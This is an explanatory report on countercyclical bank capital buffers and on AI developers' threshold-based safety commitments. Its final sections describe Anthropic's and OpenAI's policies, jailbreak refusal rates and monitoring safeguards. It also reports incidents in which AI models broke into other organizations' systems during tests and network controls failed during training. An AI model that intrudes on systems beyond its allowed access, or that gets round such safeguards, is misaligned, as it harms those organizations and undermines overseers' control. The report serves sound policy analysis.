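The Federal Reserve adopted its framework for the buffer in 2016 and has kept the rate at zero. It left the rate there in October 2016 (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Leaves Countercyclical Capital Buffer at Zero*, 2016), a year later (ABA Banking Journal, *Fed Again Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer at Zero*, 2017), and in December 2020 (RegReport, *Fed keeps big banks’ capital buffer (CCyB) requirement at 0%*, 2020). No increase since then is on record.

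The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which sets the rate in Britain, has been much more active, but it cancelled two of its increases before they took effect.

| Decision | Rate announced | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | 0.5%, from March 2017 | The committee cancelled it in July 2016, after the vote to leave the European Union |
| June and November 2017 | 0.5%, then 1% | The 1% rate applied from November 2018 |
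| December 2019 | 2%, from December 2020 | The committee cut the rate to zero in March 2020 |
| December 2021 and July 2022 | 1%, then 2% | The 2% rate applied from July 2023 |

The last step raised the buffer to the level the committee had planned before the pandemic, according to the GlobalCapital headline *UK raises countercyclical buffer to pre-Covid target*.

The 2016 cancellation shows why the notice period matters. The committee wanted banks to keep lending after the referendum, and cancelling a future requirement could help. But the requirement had not yet taken effect, so banks may have had less capital to draw on than if the buffer had been raised earlier. The notice period also gives banks a year to hope that officials will reverse an announced increase.

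The UK rate was still 2 percent on November 26, 2026, according to Takvim's *İngiltere Merkez Bankasından yapay zeka uyarısı! Küresel risk artıyor* (2026). Cyprus's rate was 1.5 percent in June, according to Cyprus Mail's *CBC keeps countercyclical buffer at 1.5 per cent* (2026). Bulgaria raised its rate to 1 percent in October 2022 and to 2 percent a year later. It will stay at 2 percent in the first quarter of 2027, according to Novinite's *Countercyclical Capital Requirement in Bulgaria Remains at 2% Amid Strong Credit Growth*. These countries show that regulators can raise the buffer without a crisis to prompt them.

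### Did European officials follow the guide?

Döme and Sigmund compared the rates that officials announced in 29 European countries between 2015 and 2023 with the rates the guide had implied two quarters earlier. If officials had followed the guide, a one-point increase in its rate would have come with an increase of about one point in the announced rate. The estimated effect was −0.03 points, practically zero. The gap and the credit ratio together explained only about 5 percent of the variation in announced rates.

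But the guide was zero in at least three-quarters of these observations, so officials had few occasions to follow it by raising the buffer. The study shows that the guide did not determine buffer rates in those years, but it is weaker evidence of what officials would do in a large credit boom.

The best predictor of a country's buffer rate was whether it had a policy of keeping the buffer positive even in ordinary times. Mondo Visione's *Basel Committee Publishes A Range Of Practices Report* (2024) describes these policies as increasingly common. Countries with such a policy had rates about one percentage point higher, and including it as a predictor raised the share of variation explained to about 44 percent. This is nearly circular, since countries that promise a positive rate will usually have one, and it doesn't explain why only some countries made the promise.

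The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, recommends that regulators also look at other indicators, such as loan growth and house prices. When Döme and Sigmund compared each country with itself over time, loan growth had no clear effect on the buffer. But when they also compared countries with one another, an extra 10 percentage points of growth in household lending over two years went with a buffer 0.25 to 0.4 percentage points higher. Their conclusion that credit indicators have no significant influence therefore seems a little too strong.

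Two other studies that they cite had similar findings. Edge and Liang found that credit growth made an increase in the buffer more likely, while the credit-to-GDP gap did not. Herz and Keller linked the buffer to house prices and bad loans. Officials may have been watching credit without trusting the Basel formula.

### Why officials might hold back

An unreliable indicator gives officials a good reason to ignore the formula, but it can't fully explain low rates. Officials who distrust the gap can use loan growth or house prices instead, as Bulgaria's central bank did when it cited strong credit growth. Random errors would also make officials raise the buffer too early about as often as too late, so noise leads to delay only if officials fear acting too early more than acting too late.

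Schammo (2019), in *Inaction in Macroprudential Supervision*, discusses inaction bias as a reason regulators might raise the buffer late. This is the tendency to delay tightening because the costs are visible now, while the benefits are uncertain and come later. Suppose a higher buffer costs the economy 1 unit every year and saves 30 units if a crisis comes, and a crisis has a 5 percent chance of happening each year. The expected saving is 1.5 units a year, so the buffer is worthwhile. But an official who serves five years has a 77 percent chance of seeing no crisis, and therefore only the costs.

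Schammo does not assume that waiting is always a mistake. An official who expects to know more next year may reasonably put off imposing losses she cannot reverse. Haubrich and Ritter made a similar case for delaying a commitment. But a financial crisis also causes irreversible losses, so uncertainty can be a reason to act early too.

The size of the immediate costs depends on how banks respond. The example bank would need another $1 billion of capital for each percentage point of buffer. If its requirement rose from 10 to 11 percent and it added no capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets from $100 billion to about $91 billion. If it instead made $1 billion of profit during the notice year and kept all of it, it could lend as much as before, but its shareholders would get no dividend. The economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig reject banks' frequent warning that higher capital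 requirements reduce lending, because banks with more capital can absorb more losses. The notice period reduces the cost to borrowers but gives shareholders a reason to oppose the increase.

Officials might also worry that raising the buffer would alarm investors by suggesting that a crisis was coming. This is hard to test, because officials who feared such a reaction would be unlikely to say so. It is not a convincing explanation for Britain, where the Bank of England regularly publishes warnings that could themselves alarm investors. In November 2026 the Bank said that global risks had intensified and that share prices looked "stretched" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*), but it kept the buffer at 2 percent.

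Pressure from banks and governments is a more plausible explanation, and Döme and Sigmund found some indirect evidence for it. In many European countries, banks pay for their own supervision. Where banks contribute nothing to it, buffer rates were about 0.4 to 0.6 percentage points higher. Supervisors who depend on banks for money may be less willing to impose costs on them, or may lack the staff to make the case.

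But only a few countries don't charge banks, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. Sweden, the only one where the government pays for everything, has high capital requirements generally. The study also found that in countries where banks did not pay, officials tended to set lower rates when the guide called for higher ones. If freedom from bank funding simply made officials readier to act on warnings, they should have set higher rates.

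Government pressure on regulators is easy to see in Britain. In a letter on October 28, 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, asked the Financial Policy Committee to deliver its bank capital reforms as quickly as possible and said he expected further proposals, according to Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026). A month later, the Bank of England proposed changes that would lower large banks' requirements by about 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets. The letter probably did not cause the proposal, because the review was already under way.

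The Bank also resisted some of the pressure, telling banks that larger cuts would put long-term growth at risk (*İngiltere Merkez Bankası, yapay zeka ve Orta Doğu risklerine dikkat çekti*, 2026). The law helps it resist by requiring the committee to put financial stability ahead of the government's economic policy (Bank of England, 2026). Still, the episode suggests that regulators shouldn't be judged by the buffer alone, because a government that cannot get the buffer lowered may get relief for banks through other capital rules.

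Divided responsibility could cause delay if several agencies had to agree. In the United States, the Federal Reserve consulted two other bank regulators before at least one of its votes to keep the buffer rate at zero, according to JD Supra. But it made the decision itself, so divided responsibility explains little about the American record. The idea has more support in Europe, where Edge and Liang found that countries with stronger arrangements for overseeing the financial system were more likely to raise the buffer. In the euro area, the European Central Bank also shares the power to act with national authorities, and Schammo quotes officials who describe this as a safeguard against national inaction.

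The explanation that best fits the United States is that regulators rely on other tools. The Federal Reserve runs a yearly stress test, which estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical severe recession, and uses the results to set a separate requirement, the stress capital buffer (Federal Reserve 2026). If the hypothetical recession is severe enough, banks must always have capital that another country would require only in a boom.

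The two requirements are not interchangeable, because officials can remove the countercyclical buffer on the day a crisis begins, whereas the stress requirement normally stays in force through a recession. The stress requirement is also slow to change in a boom. In February 2026, the Federal Reserve (2026) voted to leave each bank's requirement unchanged until 2027 while it considered public comments on its models.

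Döme and Sigmund found that European countries with higher total buffers also had higher countercyclical rates. This is weak evidence that regulators don't treat other buffers as substitutes for the countercyclical one, because the total includes the countercyclical buffer itself, measured one quarter earlier, which made a positive link almost certain.

### When zero is the right rate

Regulators are supposed to raise the buffer when credit is excessive, so a low buffer does not necessarily mean they are late. In many European countries, the credit-to-GDP gap was negative between 2015 and 2019, so the Basel guide recommended a zero rate. Döme and Sigmund report that other indicators showed no sign of excessive credit growth either. The 2020 shock came from a virus, which no measure of credit could have predicted.

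Between 2015 and 2023, the rates officials announced averaged 0.30 percent in the data, while the guide averaged 0.16 percent. On average, officials called for more capital than the formula implied, which is hard to reconcile with a simple story in which they timidly ignore its warnings.

But the announced rate was zero or very close to it in about three-quarters of the observations, and a minority of countries with rates of up to 2.5 percent raised the average. The guide is also a weak standard for judging officials if its trend still reflected the boom before 2008. A regulator who kept the buffer at zero because the gap was −20 points may have followed the guide correctly, even though its signal was bad.

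Britain's recent decisions show how hard it is to tell restraint from delay. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2025) said in December that the buffer rate would stay at 2 percent because household and company debt was low, although global risks were high. The Bank's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) said that those risks had increased but that banks had enough capital. According to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026), by July the committee judged it more likely that several of the weaknesses it was watching would cause trouble at the same time. It again kept the rate at 2 percent, which it called its neutral setting.

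Regulators assessed risk as high or rising three times without raising the buffer, but that is not clear evidence of inaction bias. Most of the dangers came from conflict in the Middle East, government debt and the share prices of AI companies. Under the Basel guidance, the buffer is not a tool for managing asset prices, and British households and companies had not borrowed heavily. Raising the rate after an energy shock could also have restricted lending when businesses were already under strain.

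## Spain's formula-based provisions and the standing buffer

The countercyclical buffer depends on officials deciding to tighten before a crisis, and many do so late or not at all. Two other designs depend less on that decision. From 2000, Spain made banks build up reserves by formula as they lent. More recently, many European regulators have kept the countercyclical buffer above zero even in ordinary times, so they can release it if a crisis arrives without warning.

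### Reserves that grow with lending

A bank makes a provision when it deducts a loss on its loans from its profit. It normally makes a *specific* provision after a borrower has run into trouble, so provisions are tiny in a boom and surge in a recession, when the bank can least afford them. Spain added *dynamic* provisions, which banks made before any particular loan went bad. Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2012), in *Macroprudential policy, countercyclical bank capital buffers and credit supply*, give a formula that can be written as:

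dynamic provision = α × growth in loans + β × total loans − specific provisions

α is an estimate of the losses already hidden in a bank's loans, and β is the average level of specific provisions over a past lending cycle. The Bank of Spain, which supervises the country's banks, set both numbers for six classes of loan. From 2005 they were 1.8 and 0.65 percent for ordinary company loans, but 0.6 and 0.11 percent for mortgages of less than 80 percent of a property's value.

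Suppose a bank has €1,000 million of ordinary company loans at the end of each year below. The losses are invented.

| € million | Boom year | Recession year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in loans during the year | 100 | 0 |
| α × growth | 1.8 | 0 |
| β × total loans | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Specific provisions | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Paid into the reserve fund, or taken out | +7.3 | −13.5 |
| Total deducted from profit | 8.3 | 6.5 |

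Without the dynamic part, the bank would have deducted 1 in the boom and 20 in the recession. With it, specific provisions cancel out, and the total deduction depends only on how much the bank has lent and how fast its lending is growing. A bank therefore can't raise its profit by being slow to admit that a loan has gone bad. Such delays are a weakness of triggers based on reported capital.

This worked only while the fund stayed between 33 and 125 percent of α times total loans, or between about €5.9 million and €22.5 million in the example. A full fund would have €9 million left after one recession year. In a second such year, the bank would need another €13.5 million but could take out only €3.1 million before reaching the floor. In late 2008 the Bank of Spain lowered the floor to 10 percent, which would give this bank another €4.1 million to use.

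No official had to judge whether credit was excessive or vote to raise provisions. But officials could rewrite the formula, and did so in both the boom and the crisis.

### What the reserves did for borrowers

Jiménez and his colleagues, two of whom worked at the Bank of Spain, tested the formula with the Bank's register of loans, which covers virtually every business loan of €6,000 or more. Many Spanish firms borrow from several banks. If two banks lend to the same firm, and the one that has to make larger provisions cuts its credit more, the firm's weakness can't explain the difference.

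The first test was the scheme's start in 2000. The researchers estimated how much each bank would have to set aside by applying the formula to its loans from late 1998, before the bank could adjust them to the new rule. The average was 0.26 percent of assets. Having to set aside an extra 0.1 percentage points led a bank to cut the credit it had promised to a given firm by about 4 percentage points, compared with the firm's other banks.

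But the firms' total credit was only about 1 percentage point lower after two quarters, and the difference was gone a quarter later because they had borrowed elsewhere. The formula had no clear effect on their assets, employment or survival. Because firms switched lenders, it also did little to slow Spain's credit boom.

Switching banks was much harder in the crisis, when banks approved almost 30 percent fewer applications from firms that were not already their customers. The size of the buffers at a firm's existing banks therefore mattered more. In the published version of the study, Jiménez, Ongena and colleagues (2017) estimate that an extra percentage point of buffer raised credit to firms by 9 percentage points, employment by 6 and the chance of survival by 1.

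The credit and survival estimates are close to those in the 2012 version, but the employment effect in that version was only 2.7 points, so the employment estimate is less certain. A full percentage point is also a large difference between banks' funds, which averaged 1.17 percent of assets at the end of 2007, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A difference of one standard deviation would change credit by about 2 percentage points, at a time when the average firm's promised credit fell by 27 percent.

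Comparing banks that lent to the same firm gives strong evidence that the reserves affected lending. This comparison is less useful for measuring effects on a firm's total credit or employment, because each firm then appears only once and the researchers have to adjust for differences between firms. Comparisons between banks also cannot show how far lending in Spain as a whole would have fallen without the scheme.

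The lower floor in 2008 had mixed results. It helped banks with the smallest funds most, and their lending to a given firm grew about 9 percentage points more than other banks' did. But the extra credit went especially to small firms with little capital. Jiménez and colleagues see this as consistent with weak banks gambling on recovery, as insolvent American thrifts did in the 1980s.

### Why the reserves ran short

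In 2012 Spain had to borrow from other euro countries to rescue its banks, despite more than a decade of dynamic provisions. The formula was designed for ordinary recessions, and even a full fund came to only 2.25 percent of ordinary company loans and 0.75 percent of the safer mortgages. If a bank lost 5 percent of its assets, the average fund, at 1.17 percent of assets, would cover less than a quarter of the loss.

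Spain's crisis was far worse than an ordinary recession. Output fell by 3.7 percent in 2009, and unemployment eventually passed 23 percent. A β based on a milder cycle was bound to be too low.

The ceiling also stopped the reserves from growing when they were most needed. At the boom-year pace in the example, a fund would be full in its fourth year, but Spain's credit boom lasted about eight years. The ceiling was meant to keep banks from building up needless reserves in a long expansion. By 2005 most banks were at or near it, and the Bank of Spain lowered it that year as part of a change to new accounting standards. The Bank also raised the formula's other numbers, but together the changes loosened the requirement for most banks, three years before the crisis.

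A formula can thus make banks start building reserves on time without making them build enough, because someone still has to guess how large the worst crisis will be. Spain's data suggest that larger reserves would have helped, since firms whose banks had set aside more kept more of their credit.

### A buffer for ordinary times

The *positive neutral* buffer needs even less information than Spain's formula. Regulators choose a rate for ordinary times, when risks are neither high nor low, and banks hold that much extra capital until a crisis. If a credit boom develops, regulators can raise the rate.

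Britain was the first country to adopt this approach. By January 2025, 17 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had some version of it, according to *Using the countercyclical capital buffer to build resilience early in the cycle* (2025), a joint survey by the European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board.

| Rate for ordinary times | Countries |
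|---|---|
| 0.5% | Greece; Cyprus (as a minimum) |
| 0.75% | Portugal |
| 1% | Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Spain |
| 1.5% | Ireland |
| 2% | Netherlands, Poland, Sweden; Iceland (as a minimum) |
| No fixed rate, but an early and gradual increase | Denmark, Norway |

Regulators mostly gave practical reasons for the standing buffer. They find it hard to recognize a dangerous boom in time, and banks need time to build capital cheaply out of profits. Regulators in fifteen countries also wanted protection from shocks unrelated to credit, such as pandemics and wars. Only two named inaction bias as a motive, though Denmark's 2017 reform was partly meant to reduce it.

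Under the older approach, Estonia's buffer stayed at zero from 2016 because debt had not persistently outgrown the economy in more than ten years. But that approach could miss the risks of a small, open economy whose banks lend heavily against property. In 2021 Estonia's central bank decided on a base buffer rate of 1 percent, to apply at all times except during a crisis and the recovery from it.

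Under the original design, officials need evidence of a dangerous boom before they can ask banks to hold extra capital. With a standing buffer, banks already hold the capital, and officials need evidence of trouble to let them use it. Miettinen and Nier, two economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), count this as an advantage in *Rethinking Macroprudential Capital Buffers* (2025). They add that supervisors with a buffer to release have less need to go easy on banks' accounting for bad loans, a form of forbearance.

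The cost depends on when banks have to build the buffer. Miettinen and Nier argue that regulators can start requiring it as soon as banks are profitable and no longer short of capital. Banks can then meet the requirement from profits or from capital they already hold above the minimum, without cutting credit. Research they review suggests that a gradual increase has little effect on loan growth, while a sudden one can be costly.

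Spain's experience in 2000 only partly supports that argument. Firms escaped the cuts by moving to less affected banks, whereas a standing buffer applies the same rate to every bank's domestic lending, so firms have fewer alternatives. European regulators' own estimates are also limited. Seventeen told the ECB and ESRB that they had weighed costs against benefits, but only seven had used a model to do it.

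### What happened to the capital released in 2020

The pandemic was the first large test of releasing buffers, but few countries had one to release. Miettinen and Nier count 17 such countries among the roughly 85 with a framework for the countercyclical buffer, and most of the 17 released their entire buffer. In the euro area, supervisors freed about €140 billion of bank capital, of which only €12 billion came from the countercyclical buffer.

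Miettinen and Nier report evidence from Hong Kong, Britain, the euro area and the EU that releasing buffers supported lending. The benefit came mainly from banks whose capital was only a little above the requirement. That makes sense, because a bank with plenty of spare capital could have gone on lending anyway. But other, much larger relief measures arrived at the same time, so the buffer's effect is hard to isolate. The IMF has recommended standing buffers to several countries, including Spain and Finland, so Miettinen and Nier, as IMF economists, are to some extent assessing their own institution's advice.

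Banks may leave released capital unused for at least two reasons. One is that another rule may still require them to hold it. The bank in the earlier example has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $12 billion of capital and a 2 percent buffer. Releasing the buffer cuts its requirement to $10 billion. But suppose its total assets are $400 billion, mostly mortgages that count as low-risk, and a separate rule requires capital of 3 percent of total assets. The bank still needs $12 billion, so the release doesn't free any capital.

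The other reason is that banks expect regulators to restore the buffer. If a bank uses $1 billion of released capital to support $10 billion of five-year loans, and regulators restore the buffer after one year, it has to find $1 billion again while the loans are still outstanding, so it may prefer to keep the capital. Banks are more likely to do this if officials release the buffer before losses have forced banks to use it.

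Regulators can promise to rebuild the buffer slowly, but the promise is time-inconsistent, because during a crisis they want banks to believe the buffer will stay low, and once the economy recovers they want to rebuild it in case of another shock. Norway's central bank tried to make its promise credible by giving dates. In March 2020 it advised cutting the buffer rate from 2.5 to 1 percent, and said it did not expect to recommend an increase before 2021 or one to take effect before 2022. It repeated this every quarter and kept to it.

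Denmark released its buffer at the same time, but the losses its authorities feared never came, and there was no sign that banks had run short of capital for lending. The authorities later rebuilt the buffer to 2.5 percent in large steps between September 2022 and March 2023. They also changed how they decide on a release, giving more weight to low bank earnings, low capital and actual loan losses. This should prevent some unnecessary releases, but waiting for losses to appear could make the next release late.

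### A permanent requirement by another name?

One objection to the standing buffer is that it is simply a higher capital requirement. Adopting it did raise requirements at the time in 14 of the 17 European countries. Most regulators say requirements will be no higher at the peak of a boom, because regulators will only have started raising them earlier, but they accept that banks will hold more capital on average over the cycle.

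The Netherlands avoided an overall increase by replacing one buffer with another. Before the pandemic, its three largest banks had to meet a 3 percent *systemic risk buffer*, a separate requirement that national authorities can use against a wide range of risks. The Dutch central bank removed it in 2020 and promised to introduce a 2 percent countercyclical buffer for all banks once the crisis had passed. This suggests that a country can have more releasable capital without more capital in total if it gives up another requirement.

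The standing buffer differs from an ordinary requirement in that officials will lower it in a crisis, but the decision to do so still depends on their judgment. Most say they would lower it if banks were cutting credit for lack of capital, or if loan losses were rising or about to rise, but few have turned these conditions into a formula. Even for building the buffer, eight countries rely more on discretion than on rules, seven give the two equal weight, and only one relies mainly on rules.

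Miettinen and Nier suggest a simpler version for countries that lack the data or staff to adjust the rate continually, with one fixed rate in normal times and zero in periods of serious stress. That would remove most decisions about the rate, but policymakers would still have to make the hardest one, when stress is serious enough to cut it to zero. An automatic release would need a threshold, but the obvious indicator, banks' reported losses, tends to come late.

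A high standing rate can also leave little room to raise the buffer in a boom. Some officials treat 2.5 percent, the highest rate that foreign banks automatically have to match, as a cap. By January 2025 no country in the European Economic Area had gone above it. Sweden and the Netherlands say they would exceed 2.5 percent if risks were high enough, but their standing rate of 2 percent is only half a percentage point below it.

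### Two buffers for the same shock

Some countries object that the systemic risk buffer already serves this purpose. Italy has used it to build up releasable capital, partly because Italian officials doubt that EU law allows a countercyclical buffer when risks are not elevated. They also like being able to introduce the systemic risk buffer without the usual 12 months' notice. Spain had similar legal doubts about the countercyclical buffer but got around them by defining its 1 percent rate as covering a "standard" level of cyclical risk, so that there is always some risk to justify it.

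About 70 percent of countries without a standing buffer see an overlap with other requirements, compared with about 25 percent of those that have one. The countries that adopted the buffer may have designed their rules to avoid overlap, or may have been less worried about it to begin with.

A country's systemic risk buffer, unlike its countercyclical buffer, applies to foreign banks only if their own regulators agree. Large banks must also hold debt that can absorb losses if they fail. Raising the systemic risk buffer can increase this requirement twice, because the buffer enters the calculation in two places, while the countercyclical buffer enters in only one. Two countries that require the same amount of releasable capital could therefore impose different burdens on their banks by using different buffers.

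In December 2025 the ECB proposed merging the various buffers into two, one that authorities can release and one that they cannot. Italy and Estonia would then use the same instrument against the same kind of shock. But EU lawmakers would have to choose between the rules that now apply to each buffer, including how much notice banks get and whether foreign regulators have to match it. They would also have to decide how much of banks' existing capital to put in the releasable buffer.

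## AI companies' promises to stop or slow at set capability levels

Since 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it has them. These policies are closer to the 1991 bank law, which requires precautions when a measurement crosses a set threshold, than to a standing buffer, which banks must hold before there is any sign of danger. The companies adopted the policies voluntarily and have rewritten them several times.

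### One commitment in four parts

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes promises that if an AI model has a certain capability, its developer will delay releasing or developing it until certain safeguards are in place. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and, through her, has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI.

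His main example is chemical and biological weapons. Few people know how to make one that could kill on a large scale, and very few of them want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would make that knowledge available to anyone who could use the model. The commitment has the same parts as a financial trigger.

| Part | In Karnofsky's example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | How much the model helps a malicious amateur with perhaps $50,000 and six months to make and release a catastrophic weapon |
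| Threshold | A substantial chance of success, for instance above 10 percent |
| Action | Release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this help, and store it only where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it; if that isn't possible, do neither |
| Override | An optional escape clause, for when a rival that makes no such promise is close to building a more capable model |

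Theft matters because anyone with a copy of a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, can undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests.

The indicator is the hardest part to measure. The ideal test would give amateurs a laboratory and the model, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run this test, because it would mean making and releasing real weapons. It would also need many participants. If 20 amateurs tried and all failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 10 percent would take 29 attempts, all of them failures.

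Developers therefore use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, questions about biology and chemistry. Because these are easier than making a weapon, a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky suggests acting when tests show the threshold is near, which leaves a margin for error. Testers might miss an ability that better prompts or extra tools would bring out, or mistake memorized answers for skill.

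Such a commitment is attractive partly because people can agree on it without agreeing about the danger. Those who expect dangerous models soon will expect safeguards soon, while sceptics will expect the company to pay for some tests and little else. Transformer, a publication about AI, defends the approach as evidence-based policy because restrictions begin only when there is evidence they are needed.

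Neither Karnofsky nor Transformer expected voluntary promises to be enough. Karnofsky wrote that people should not expect these promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also thought they suited sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

### Anthropic's pledge and its revisions

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), named after laboratory biosafety levels. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer) if its models' abilities outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined.

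The changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the main revisions before the pledge was dropped.

| Revision | What changed |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | A case argued for each model replaced tests fixed in advance; full evaluations could be up to six months apart instead of three; a threshold for AI research ability was added |
| March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programs was added, and the AI research threshold was split in two |
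| May 2025 | The ASL-3 security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders |

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard and began applying ASL-3 safeguards to some models. It explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and that a few employees who might steal a model made little difference. This argument is reasonable, but a company that changes a standard in the month it starts to apply it can't easily prove to outsiders that it acted on the argument rather than for convenience.

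The policy seems to have changed what Anthropic did. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better *classifiers*, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous material. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. Anthropic is judging its own policy, but the classifiers and the other companies' policies do exist.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, drops the general pledge to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

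A narrower promise to delay remains in an appendix. It covers "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

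Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is when the pressure to cut corners would be greatest. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July 8, still has an appendix on competitors. Anthropic's chief executive and its "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the risks are acceptable. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that rivals already pose.

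Anthropic's first reason for the change was that its thresholds had proved vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, which was inconclusive too, and more powerful models were available before such studies finished.

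Anthropic also doubted that one company could provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. It cited a report in which the research organization RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. It also argued that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

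In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders consider this a broken promise and that some now give no weight to any AI company's safety commitments. Semafor quotes a board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". At least one critic recalls Anthropic employees using the same image to explain how firmly the old policy bound them.

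*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing safeguards. This is compatible with the critics' complaint, because the pledge was about future models and Anthropic could drop it without changing anything about the models it already had.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed the company to continue developing a model only if its risk after safeguards was "high" or below. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development too.

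A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI can therefore end the halt by writing a standard and deciding that the company has met it. A group of company leaders reviews the test results, using "holistic judgment" as well as scores, and recommends what to do. Senior management can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

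The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Having to announce the change makes the override less attractive to use, as in Lohmann's model of central banking. However, OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met most of the conditions.

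On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was developing. On September 1 it concluded that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built another test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Experts then tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found new flaws and turned them into working attacks. The definition of the capability level refers to "many" systems, so OpenAI had to generalize from a few, and it erred on the side of caution.

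Whether OpenAI obeyed its framework depends on when the duty to halt began. It paused much of its work on Astra in August, but some training and testing continued under tighter controls. On a strict reading, all development should have stopped once the company had good reason to think the model was Critical. OpenAI could plausibly reply that it only suspected this until September 1 and had set stricter standards by then, since the framework requires a halt only until such standards exist.

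But OpenAI had also promised in the framework to update it before any model became Critical. On August 18 OpenAI was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was thus deciding what a Critical model needed when it already had a model that might be one and a release depended on the answer, which is the situation that writing rules in advance is supposed to prevent.

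The framework doesn't specify numerically how much risk is acceptable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor. If refusals were the only safeguard and each attempt had an independent chance of working, someone who made five attempts would have a 36 percent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also uses classifiers and monitoring, and it limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. It judged that these safeguards together reduced the risk enough, though a different panel could have decided to wait based on the same figures.

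### What set off the pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped or delayed some work in the second half of 2026.

| Company and time | What it stopped or delayed | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Some training for two weeks; its largest planned run until August 28 | A security incident during testing, and evidence that Astra might be Critical |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training, for several weeks | Came after security incidents during testing |
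| OpenAI, September | Training and testing of its most capable models, for 11 days | A second security incident |
| OpenAI, September | The planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | The start of its next model's main training, by at least six weeks | A decision to require better security and alignment |

A written capability threshold played a part in only the first of these. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the incident and the early findings about Astra as reasons to slow down. But the company's September account says the two-week pause followed the incident, in which Astra was not involved. The threshold had a clearer effect on how OpenAI handled Astra. Once OpenAI suspected the model was Critical, it required the strictest security for work on Astra and monitored all use of the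 model with tools.

Anthropic's August measures and OpenAI's September pause were both reactions to something that had gone wrong. Anthropic described its measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into other organizations' systems during badly configured tests. OpenAI's pause, which lasted 11 days according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, followed a failure of its network controls during training.

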